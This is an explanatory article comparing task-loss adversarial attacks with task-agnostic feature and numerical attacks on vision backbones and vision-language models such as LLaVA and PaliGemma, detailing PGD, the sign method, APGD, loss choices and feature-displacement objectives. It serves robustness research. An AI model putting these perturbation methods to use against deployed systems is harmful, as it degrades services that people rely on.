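# Task-agnostic perturbations compared with task-targeted adversarial attacks

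## What are task-targeted and task-agnostic attacks?

An adversarial attack is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model's output wrong. In the best-known case, a change too faint for a person to notice makes a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. The attacker does not alter the model itself. Most research on such attacks deals with a model that does one task, and the attacker computes the change to make the model fail at that task.

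A task-targeted attack works by raising the loss (the score that measures error) on one task, so "task-loss attack" is the more exact name. A task-agnostic attack is computed without reference to any task. The attacker looks for a change that disturbs the network's internal computation, expecting every task that relies on that computation to suffer. Nearly everything known about how the two compare comes from image encoders and small open vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). Large commercial systems may behave differently.

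### Backbones, heads and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Many vision systems divide these steps into two parts. A large network, the backbone, turns the image into numbers that describe it, called features. A much smaller part, the head, turns those features into the answer to one task, such as a class label or a map of which pixels belong to which object. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) write the backbone as $f$ and the head as $g$, so the whole system computes $g(f(x))$ for an image $x$. In one set-up, they trained a classification head and a segmentation head on the same public backbone, DINOv2, whose weights they kept frozen. Two applications built this way differ only in their last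 few operations.

Most of these backbones are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and carries one vector per patch, called a patch token, through all its layers. It also carries one extra vector, the class token, which comes to summarise the whole image.

Vision-language models typically use an image's patch tokens but not its class token. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into patch tokens and an alignment layer converts each of them into a vector of the size the language model expects. The language model receives these vectors in one sequence with the vectors for the words of the prompt. It writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each one based on the image, the prompt and the words already written. Captioning and question answering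 use the same encoder and differ only in the prompt, so the language model plays the role that a head plays in a simpler system.

The image is also easier to attack than the prompt. Words reach the language model as vectors from a fixed table, whereas image patches are converted to vectors that can take any value, so a slight change in the pixels slightly changes the model's input. For this reason, Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) perturb only the image in *Induced Numerical Instability*.

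### Loss, gradient, budget and access

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image, usually to push the loss up. The tool for both is the gradient. Taken with respect to the input, it gives one number for every colour value of every pixel: how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. With $y$ for the correct answer and $\delta$ for the change to the image, an attack on a task's loss $L$ solves

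$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

The condition under the maximum is the budget, which limits the change in any colour value to $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually give $\varepsilon$ in 255ths of the pixel range because ordinary image files store 256 levels. Budgets vary between papers. Mei and colleagues allow 2/255 and 4/255, Pulfer and colleagues 8/255, and Wong and colleagues 16/255. The common solver is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each.

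To compute a gradient, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning the network's architecture and weights. Black-box access gives the attacker only the network's outputs, and grey-box access gives some of its parts, such as the vision encoder of a vision-language model but not its language model. An attacker without white-box access to the victim model can compute the perturbation on a different model and try it on the victim. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

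### "Targeted" has an older meaning

In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for a particular wrong output, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a dog. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. This distinction is separate from whether an attack is task-targeted, and Pulfer and colleagues point out that task-targeted and task-agnostic attacks can each be targeted or untargeted. A task-targeted attacker who works on a classifier's loss can aim for "ostrich" or for anything except "dog". A task-agnostic attacker, who never looks at the classifier, can push the image's features towards a chosen point in feature space or as far as possible from where they started.

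In the experiments that matter most for the comparison, both the task-agnostic and the task-targeted attacks are untargeted. Pulfer and colleagues and Mei and colleagues push features away from their clean values without aiming for particular target values, and Wong and colleagues do not specify an output either. These results therefore show how well a perturbation breaks a system, but not how well it steers one toward a chosen output.

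### Three objectives

Task-agnostic attacks come in two forms. A feature attack moves the backbone's features away from their clean values. A numerical attack targets the model's arithmetic. Computers store each number in a limited number of bits, so they often have to round a result to the nearest value the format can hold, which introduces rounding error. Wong and colleagues tried to find images that make this error large throughout a vision-language model running in float16, a 16-bit format.

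| Attack | What the attacker maximises | Labels | Head | Backbone | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss attack | The loss of one task | Yes, or the model's own answer to the clean image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature attack | The distance between perturbed and clean features | No | No | Yes | No |
| Numerical attack | Rounding error, approximated by the size of activations | No | No task loss, but gradients pass through the language model | Yes | In the ideal objective only |

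*What the attacker must know in order to compute each perturbation with gradients.*

A task-loss attack can work without a human label if the attacker uses the model's output on the clean image as the reference and pushes the perturbed image's output away from it, as Pulfer and colleagues do. The attacker still needs the head, because the loss is computed from its output.

The attack in the numerical row is harder to classify. Its ideal objective is the summed gap between every operation's exact result and its stored result, which can't be written down without knowing the number format. Computing exact results for every operation in a large model is infeasible, so Wong and colleagues replace the gap with the magnitude of the activations, because rounding error grows with the size of the number being rounded. The replacement has no term for the format, even though the model that supplied the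 gradients ran in float16. The attack is task-agnostic in the sense that it uses no correct answer and no task loss. However, it optimises each image together with the task's prompt, and it needs more access than a feature attack on the encoder because it sends gradients back through the whole model, including the language model.

Wong and colleagues present this as a failure mode distinct from adversarial perturbation, arguing that ordinary attacks maximise a model's loss, while theirs maximises how far the model's output changes in magnitude. This distinguishes the numerical attack from the task-loss attack, but not from the feature attack, which also has no task loss and is also designed to cause a large change in what the network computes. Their account covers functional sensitivity as well as rounding error. Functional sensitivity is how much a network's exact output changes when its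 input changes slightly, whatever the precision, and every adversarial attack exploits it.

### One backbone, many applications

Few organisations train their own large vision backbone. Most download a public one and add a head or adapt the weights a little. Pulfer and colleagues study task-agnostic attacks because this practice means that classification, segmentation, depth estimation, image retrieval and question answering may all run on the same published weights. An attacker can download those weights too, which gives them white-box access to most of a system even if its owner never released any of it.

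An attacker who uses the task loss needs more than access to the encoder. They must also obtain or guess the head, and must compute a new perturbation for each task. Mei and colleagues point out that for an image a vision-language model might face under $m$ different tasks, the conventional attack needs $m$ perturbed versions, each with its own labels and its own gradients through the full model. Their feature attack needs one version and only the encoder, and they report that it ran about eight times faster than an established attack on the whole model. Pulfer and colleagues likewise attacked PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, by disturbing the features of its image encoder, SigLIP, without running the much larger language model behind it.

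This holds only while the victim's backbone stays close to the public one. Pulfer and colleagues found that perturbations mostly still worked after light adaptation with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but lost most of their effect once the owner retrained all the weights. Both kinds of attack transferred to a different backbone only sometimes, with no clear pattern.

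### Why random noise is the baseline

Any change to an image might worsen a model's output. To show that an attack's specific pattern matters, a researcher has to compare it with an arbitrary change of the same size, such as random noise. Wong and colleagues use two kinds of noise at their budget of 16/255, one drawn uniformly from the permitted range and the other Gaussian, cut off at the edges of that range.

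Random noise is a weak attack for geometric reasons. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares the length of the smallest perturbation that flips a classifier's label with the length that random perturbations can reach while still leaving the label unchanged with high probability. For linear classifiers, which decide by the sign of a weighted sum of the input values, the second length exceeds the first by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. If 1% of random perturbations are allowed to flip the label, the factor is at least 15 for an input of 2,500 values. The same formula gives about 119 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

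Only the part of a perturbation that points straight towards the decision boundary brings the input closer to it. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. Nearly all of the random noise therefore moves the input parallel to the boundary, whereas the gradient points towards the boundary.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned this into a statement about probability. Take an image at distance $r$ from a flat boundary and draw a random perturbation from a ball of radius $R$, at least as large as $r$. With $n$ input values, the chance that the label flips is at most

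$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. They then tested the idea on two standard networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A simple gradient attack could flip the label of 94% of correctly classified images for one network and 97% for the other. For each of these vulnerable images they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.5% of the images on the first network and 1.4% on the second.

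Real networks are still less resistant to noise than the formula implies. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values, the bound for noise ten times the attack's size is about one flip in ten million draws. In the experiment, at least one of 2,000 draws flipped the label for roughly 41% of the vulnerable test images in the median pair of classes. Curved boundaries may explain part of this difference. The measurement may also contribute, because Sutton and colleagues searched along a single gradient direction, and the true distance to the boundary could be shorter than the one they recorded. The theory also applies only if typical images are some distance from the boundary. In a model where that margin is zero, random noise keeps flipping labels however many dimensions there are.

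The attacks compared here limit the change to each pixel, not the overall length of the perturbation. Sutton and colleagues caution that under such a limit the overall length grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the harm from noise need not fade as images get larger. The gap between noise and a chosen perturbation still remains. Suppose a linear classifier gives all its inputs weights of equal size. Moving every pixel in the right direction by the full budget shifts the score by about $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical shift from uniform noise at the same budget, because the random contributions largely cancel. For a 224×224 colour image, this factor is roughly 670.

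Shared backbones also respond differently to noise-like damage and deliberately chosen perturbations. Pulfer and colleagues call a system robust if it keeps working under ordinary degradation and secure if it keeps working under attack. Their DINOv2 classifier scored 96.3% on clean images, 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring, but a task-loss attack reduced its score to zero. The system would have passed a test that used only noise or compression.

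Doing more damage than random noise is a weak test, because it shows only that the optimiser found a harmful direction, which task-loss attacks and feature attacks also do. Wong and colleagues show that their images usually do more damage than noise at the same budget, which makes the images adversarial in the ordinary sense. Testing whether the damage comes from the arithmetic requires comparing the images with a feature attack at the same budget or running the same images at higher precision.

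## How does an attack on a task's loss work?

A task-loss attack searches within the budget for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss at $x+\delta$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this search in a defence in which the trainer picks weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach. The maximisation over $\delta$ is still the usual way to define an attack. Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, apply the same maximisation to signal-recovery algorithms that are not trained on data. The attack works there too, because it needs only an output that is differentiable in the input and some small input change that changes the output a lot.

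### The sign method

An attacker can't try every perturbation of an image with 150,528 colour values, so the sign method replaces the loss with a linear approximation. For small $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

The sum has one term per colour value, and the budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately. The attacker therefore gains most by changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative:

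$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one forward and one backward pass. For logistic regression, which decides by a weighted sum of the inputs, it gives the exact worst case. With a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a small nonlinear network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images.

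Later evidence goes against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around an image, although their sign method still works. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they compute a different linear function in each region of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its sign-method version lie in different regions, and that the network bends more along the sign direction than along a random one. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) expanded a class score to second order, which accounts for how fast the gradient changes. They found that first- and second-order sensitivity were both elevated around adversarial examples close to the original image. The gradient is therefore likely to change on the way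 to the edge of the budget, so an attacker has reason to recompute it.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step. With the budget as a limit on each pixel, it runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
3. Send the gradient back to the pixels.
4. Move every colour value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of its derivative's sign.
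5. Pull any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value back to that limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Mei and colleagues, for example, use 100 steps of 1/255. At their smaller budget of 2/255, a pixel can go from its clean value to the limit in two steps, so the remaining 98 mostly revise whether each pixel should be raised or lowered.

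The loss has many local maxima, and PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet their losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find much better maxima.

That conjecture assumes a well-tuned attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's result depends heavily on the step size and that the best step size differs between models. Their version, APGD, adjusts the step size automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points,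 which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and then more often. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Each move carries over a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

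Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist attack. With the standard classification loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. But the average gain was small. The best single version of PGD left 54.84% of images correctly classified, and APGD left 54.00%. On these models, changing the loss while keeping APGD had a larger effect than changing the optimiser, lowering the figure to 49.46%.

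### A loss for each kind of output

A classifier's head produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. A margin loss compares the correct class directly with its strongest rival:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

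The logit margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, whereas cross-entropy can rise a good deal without the classifier's answer changing. Pulfer and colleagues also use a margin for classification, but they compute it from probabilities instead of logits.

In segmentation, the head produces a set of class scores for every pixel, so the usual loss is the average of the per-pixel classification losses. Cross-entropy's gradient with respect to a pixel's correct logit has size $1-p_y$, which is close to one when the model is already badly wrong about the pixel and close to zero when it is confidently right. A plain average therefore tends to focus the attack on pixels that are already misclassified. An attacker can counter this by giving those pixels less weight.

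A vision-language model produces text, so its loss needs a reference text. Mei and colleagues write the standard attack as maximising

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta, t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x+\delta,\, t\big),$$

where $t$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the tokens of the reference caption. The attacker feeds the reference into the language model, reads the probability it gives to each correct next token, and sends the gradient of the sum back to the image. Question answering works the same way, with the question as the prompt and the answer as the reference. Raising this loss makes one particular wording unlikely. It does not guarantee a false caption, since the model could still describe the picture correctly in other words.

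| Task | Reference the attacker needs | What the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | One class label | Head and backbone |
| Segmentation | A class for every pixel | Head and backbone |
| Captioning | A caption, plus the prompt | Language model, alignment layer and vision encoder |
| Question answering | An answer, plus the question | Language model, alignment layer and vision encoder |

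*What a task-loss attack requires for each kind of output.*

The items in the last two rows require a lot of computation, which the attacker must repeat for every task. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models Mei and colleagues attacked, most of the computation in each PGD step happens in a language model of about seven billion parameters. A vision transformer the size of its encoder has about 300 million.

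An attacker could instead add the losses of several tasks and compute one perturbation for the sum. This saves little work, because the attacker still needs the reference and the head for every task. The tasks also share one perturbation budget, so a stronger effect on one can weaken the effect on another.

### Why the damage follows the head

The gradient reaches the pixels by way of the head. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the backbone's features with respect to the pixels. Suppose the head is linear, with a weight vector $w_y$ for the correct class and $w_j$ for its strongest rival. The gradient of the margin loss is then

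$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (w_j - w_y).$$

Only movement along $w_j - w_y$ in feature space changes the score difference between the two classes. Multiplying by $J^\top$ converts this direction into a gradient over pixels. The sign method then moves the features along the direction as far as the linear approximation and the budget allow.

Now consider a second head on the same backbone that reads a different direction, $u$. To first order, the attack changes its output by

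$$\varepsilon \sum_i (J^\top u)_i \; \mathrm{sign}\big(J^\top (w_j - w_y)\big)_i.$$

If the two heads are sensitive to unrelated pixel changes, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the attack disturbs the second head about as much as random noise of the same size would. In practice the changes usually overlap to some extent, because both heads share $J$, and the backbone amplifies some pixel patterns more than others regardless of the head. But the objective doesn't include harm to the second head. If changing a pixel in one direction would help the attack slightly and changing it in the opposite direction would ruin the other task, the attack changes it in the first direction. Pulfer and colleagues note that the result may not be adversarial for another task, and Mei and colleagues saw little effect when they tried caption attacks on question answering and the reverse.

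### When the attacker's gradients vanish

Rounding error can also weaken an attack, by spoiling the gradient that the attacker relies on. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, $1-p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to zero, so the whole gradient shrinks. PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic small derivatives can round to zero and lose their sign.

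If the correct logit leads its only serious rival by 20, the rival's probability is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In float32, the common 32-bit format, $p_y$ then rounds to exactly 1, so $1-p_y$ is zero and the attacker loses the term that would lower the correct score. Float32 can still store the rival's probability, but in float16, where the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, it rounds to zero and the rival's term disappears too. The gradient is then zero, so its sign is zero everywhere and the attack doesn't change the image.

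The model then looks robust when the attack has merely stalled. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 classifier from an earlier paper on controlling neural level sets. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy. Almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which can't change the classifier's decisions, made PGD far more effective. Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients, cut accuracy to 47.99%. When a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, that strongly suggests its gradients are at fault.

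A margin loss avoids the softmax, so the gradients of the two logits keep the weights 1 and −1 however confident the model is. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 100-step attack with different losses on the level-sets classifier. Accuracy was 79.12% under attack with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss. Numerical error probably explains a gap this large, because when one rival class holds nearly all the remaining probability, the exact gradient of cross-entropy is a scaled-down copy of the margin loss's gradient, with the same signs.

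Very large or very small logits can still make a margin loss less effective. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. In their tests, the plain margin loss was up to 21% worse than this scaled version and never more than 5% better.

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits. An earlier version of their method divides all logits by the top class's lead over the second, so that the lead becomes 1 and the softmax no longer saturates. Their 2025 version recalculates the best lead at every step. Too large a lead saturates the softmax, while too small a lead requires dividing the logits by a large number, which also shrinks the gradient. With only two classes, the best lead under their formula is about 1.28, but a lead of 1 gives about 97% of the maximum gradient.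 This fits their results, in which the two versions never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

On the level-sets classifier, rescaling lowered accuracy to about 40%, as the margin loss did. On the other models, it lowered accuracy by at most four points more than plain cross-entropy did, and often by much less. Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to floating-point error too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Rescaling also gives more weight to the third and lower classes, which could improve the attack even in exact arithmetic. Their theory also treats the error as fixed and divides it by the size of the gradient. This suits the subtraction $1-p_y$, where the rounding error is relative to 1 however small the result is, but in most of the backward pass rounding error shrinks along with the numbers. Repeating the plain cross-entropy attack in 64-bit precision would show how much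 of the gain comes from floating-point error.

The same factor, $1-p$, appears for every token of a reference caption. A token whose predicted probability is close to 1 contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and in float16 it may contribute nothing at all unless the software computes the softmax at higher precision. Wong and colleagues ran their models in float16, which affects any comparison with their numerical attack. A task-loss attack could do little damage because its gradients had vanished, and the numerical attack would then look stronger than it is.

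## How can an attack displace a model's internal features?

A feature attack drops the head from the calculation. With $D$ as a measure of how far the features have moved from their clean values, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big).$$

PGD solves this problem the same way it solves one with a task loss. The attacker must choose which layer and tokens to measure and how $D$ defines displacement. These choices matter because an unknown head may respond strongly to one displacement and not at all to another of the same size.

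### Distance and direction in a small example

Suppose a backbone multiplies its three inputs by 2, 3 and 10, so the input $x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ gives the features $z = (0.6, 0.6, 1.0)$. Head A computes $z_1 + 0.2z_3$ and head B computes $z_2 + 0.2z_3$. Both output 0.8 for the clean input, and each is correct as long as its output is positive. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, which makes the arithmetic simpler than limiting the change to each value.

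Head A equals $2x_1 + 2x_3$ in terms of the inputs, so a task-loss attack on A lowers $x_1$ and $x_3$ by the same amount, which takes A to −0.61. Head B also depends on $x_3$, so it falls too, but only to 0.09, which is still correct. An attack on B takes B to −1.00 and leaves A at 0.25.

An attacker who has only the backbone can see that it multiplies $x_3$ by 10, so spending the whole budget on $x_3$ moves the features furthest. If the attacker lowers $x_3$ by 0.5, both heads' outputs fall to −0.2. Neither output falls as far as it would under that head's own task-loss attack, but both heads are now wrong. If the attacker raises $x_3$ by 0.5 instead, the features move just as far, but both outputs rise to 1.8, which is further from an error than before the attack.

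| Perturbation | Head A | Head B | Distance the features move | Cosine with clean features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Task-loss attack on A | −0.61 | 0.09 | 3.61 | −0.65 |
| Task-loss attack on B | 0.25 | −1.00 | 3.04 | −0.69 |
| Lower $x_3$ by 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 5.00 | −0.61 |
| Raise $x_3$ by 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 0.85 |
| Minimise the cosine | −0.27 | −0.27 | 1.75 | −1.00 |

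*Five ways to spend the same input budget on a backbone with two heads.*

Cosine similarity, unlike distance, distinguishes lowering $x_3$ from raising it. It measures the angle between two vectors regardless of their lengths, and ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Here it is −0.61 when the attacker lowers $x_3$ and 0.85 when the attacker raises it.

An attacker trying to minimise the cosine would change all three inputs. Moving each input slightly past zero multiplies the features by −0.34, so the cosine is −1. The features move only about a third as far as in the $x_3$ attacks, yet both heads fail. The output of any other linear head without a constant term would also change sign, because it too would be multiplied by −0.34. When the cosine is above −1, it is only a rough guide to which heads will fail. The attack on head A lowers it to −0.65, below the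 −0.61 of the attack that broke both heads, but head B still answers correctly.

### Earlier objectives, 2015 to 2019

Sabour and colleagues attacked hidden layers as early as 2015, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. Their attack is targeted: it gives one image the internal features of another. In the notation of *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker takes a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$ and looks for

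$$\arg\min_{I} \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta,$$

where $\phi_k$ gives the features at layer $k$ and $\delta$ is the pixel budget. The attacker needs a guide image of a different class and a choice of layer, but no target label. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues also converted the perturbed features back into pictures, and these resembled the guide image.

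An attack that changes a model's internal features can still be specific to one task. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes Nathan Inkawhich's Feature Distribution Attack, which uses auxiliary models to estimate how likely a layer's features are to come from a given class. The attacker then pushes an image's features towards those typical of the class they want the classifier to output. The attack is tied to classification because the auxiliary models need class labels.

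Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, pushed features away from their clean values without aiming at any particular replacement. They wanted a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the answer for most images. For a small perturbation, layer $i$ changes by approximately $J_i(x)\,\delta$, where $J_i(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. They therefore looked for the $\delta$ that maximises

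$$\sum_{j} \|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p = L,$$

summed over a batch of 64 images. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, and the largest stretch it achieves is the corresponding singular value. They set $p=\infty$, which limits each pixel separately, and $q=10$, which gives most weight to the features that change most.

For an early layer of VGG-19, a common image classifier, the stacked matrix would need about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets never build it. They use automatic differentiation to multiply vectors by the matrix and its transpose, and repeat the update

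$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\big(J^\top \psi_q(J\delta)\big)$$

until it settles, where $\psi_q$ raises the size of each entry to the power $q-1$ and keeps its sign. They then scale the result to the budget. This is the sign method applied to displacement.

In the linear approximation, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ move the layer's output equally far, so the method does not determine the sign of the singular vector. In the small example, the largest singular value is 10 and its vector points along $x_3$. One sign gives a perturbation that breaks both heads and the other gives one that strengthens both, and the method does not distinguish between them. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) uses the same objective but limits how many pixels may change.

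In the same year, Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, managed without any images in the objective. They feed the perturbation itself to the network, starting from random noise, and maximise

$$\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \bar{l}_i(\delta),$$

where $\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ is the mean activation of convolutional layer $i$. After each step they clip the perturbation to 10/255. They found that the product produced stronger perturbations than a plain sum. A plain sum would let a layer with large activations dominate, whereas the logarithm makes a doubling count equally at every layer. The attack does not always avoid data completely, because one of their two stopping rules is to halt when the perturbation works best on a small held-out set of images.

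The method assumes that a pattern that strongly activates the network on its own will also disrupt it when added to a photograph. This is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network, but it often happened. The perturbations changed the predicted label for between 44% and 82% of ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. In the small example, raising the activations would increase the outputs of both heads, because their weights are all positive or zero. In a real classifier, features that support the correct class may also support rival classes, so strong spurious activation can raise a rival's score above that of the correct class.

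*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) extended the idea, again by "overfiring" neurons at several layers. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), this version worked for image recognition, segmentation and depth estimation. Both methods closely resemble the numerical attack of Wong and colleagues, which also maximises the size of activations, but for each image separately.

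Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which raises some activations and lowers others. They had noticed that images attacked through the classifier's output kept much of their original content in the deeper layers. A picture they reconstructed from the features of a PGD-attacked image looked very similar to the clean one, which suggested that another task built on the same features could still work.

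Their attack therefore tries to erase what the network has detected and add evidence of things that are not there. At every position in a layer, they compare each activation in the clean image with the mean across channels (the separate feature detectors of that layer). Let $S$ be the set of activations above the mean. The attacker then maximises

$$\log \big\| l(x+\delta)_{\,\text{outside } S} \big\|_2 - \log \big\| l(x+\delta)_{\,\text{in } S} \big\|_2,$$

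summed over all the layers it attacks. Membership of $S$ stands in for "supports the current prediction", so the attack needs neither a label nor the head. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since a strong activation may have nothing to do with the prediction.

Dispersion reduction makes one layer's activations more alike by minimising their standard deviation. The objective does not include the clean image's features. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, compare this to lowering a picture's contrast until objects are hard to recognise. At the optimum, every activation in the layer has the same value, leaving no differences for later layers to use.

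A fuller version of the work, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, gives an argument for why this should hurt any task. Let $a$ be the features and $w_c$ the weights that produce the correct class's logit. Reducing the standard deviation shrinks the features towards their mean, which changes the logit by an amount proportional to

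$$-\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}.$$

Lu and colleagues conclude that the logit must fall as long as $w_c$ and $a$ are aligned, as they should be for a correctly classified image. But by aligned they mean that the product $w_c^\top a$ is large, which can happen without a positive covariance between weights and features. In the small example, head A has weights (1, 0, 0.2) and a clean output of 0.8, yet the covariance is negative, and shrinking all three features to their mean of 0.73 raises the output to 0.88. Even when the correct logit falls, the answer changes only if another logit exceeds it. Dispersion reduction may therefore often work, but the argument does not prove that it always will.

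Fast Feature Fool raises activations and dispersion reduction evens them out, yet both can change a network's output. Raising activations is therefore only one way to corrupt features.

### Cosine similarity in vision transformers

Most recent feature attacks on vision transformers measure the change in the features' direction. Pulfer and colleagues run 50 steps of PGD to minimise

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta) - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\big),$$

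where $\mu$ is the average feature vector over a set of training images. Here $f$ can return the class token, the patch tokens or both.

The attack subtracts the mean feature vector $\mu$ because features often have a large component in common. Suppose the mean is (10, 0), an image has features (10, 1), and an attack changes them to (10, −1). The cosine between the original and changed features is 0.98, so their direction from the origin barely changes. After subtracting the mean, the features are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. The attacker needs some sample images to calculate $\mu$, but not their labels. The gain is modest. Across four backbones, the attack with centring lowered the classifier's accuracy by between 0.2 and 3 percentage points more than the same attack without it.

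If an attack starts at the clean image, its exact gradient is zero, because the cosine is at its maximum of 1 there and squared distance is at its minimum. Pulfer and colleagues' printed algorithm starts at this point and would stay there in exact arithmetic, though rounding error in the computed gradient may be enough to move it. Starting from a small random perturbation, as PGD often does, avoids the problem.

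Pulfer and colleagues also attacked each of the 12 layers of a small DINOv2 model. Attacking the patch tokens of the last layer left a classifier with 0.1% accuracy, while attacking those of the fifth layer left it with 72.6%. Lu and colleagues, however, found that dispersion reduction worked best on the middle layers of their source network. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the same network they tested, whose heads take their input from the last layer. Lu and colleagues needed perturbations that would transfer to other networks, and they expected the simpler features of earlier layers to be more widely shared. They also point out that activations near the output already vary little, so dispersion reduction has less variation to remove there.

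Mei and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed patch tokens at the output of a vision-language model's encoder, without subtracting a mean. They compared several measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 2/255, using CIDEr, a caption score based on weighted word overlap with human captions. Attacking cosine similarity lowered the score from 115.5 on clean images to 10.8, while attacking Euclidean distance lowered it only to 46.9, as the small example would suggest.

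### Attacking attention as well as features

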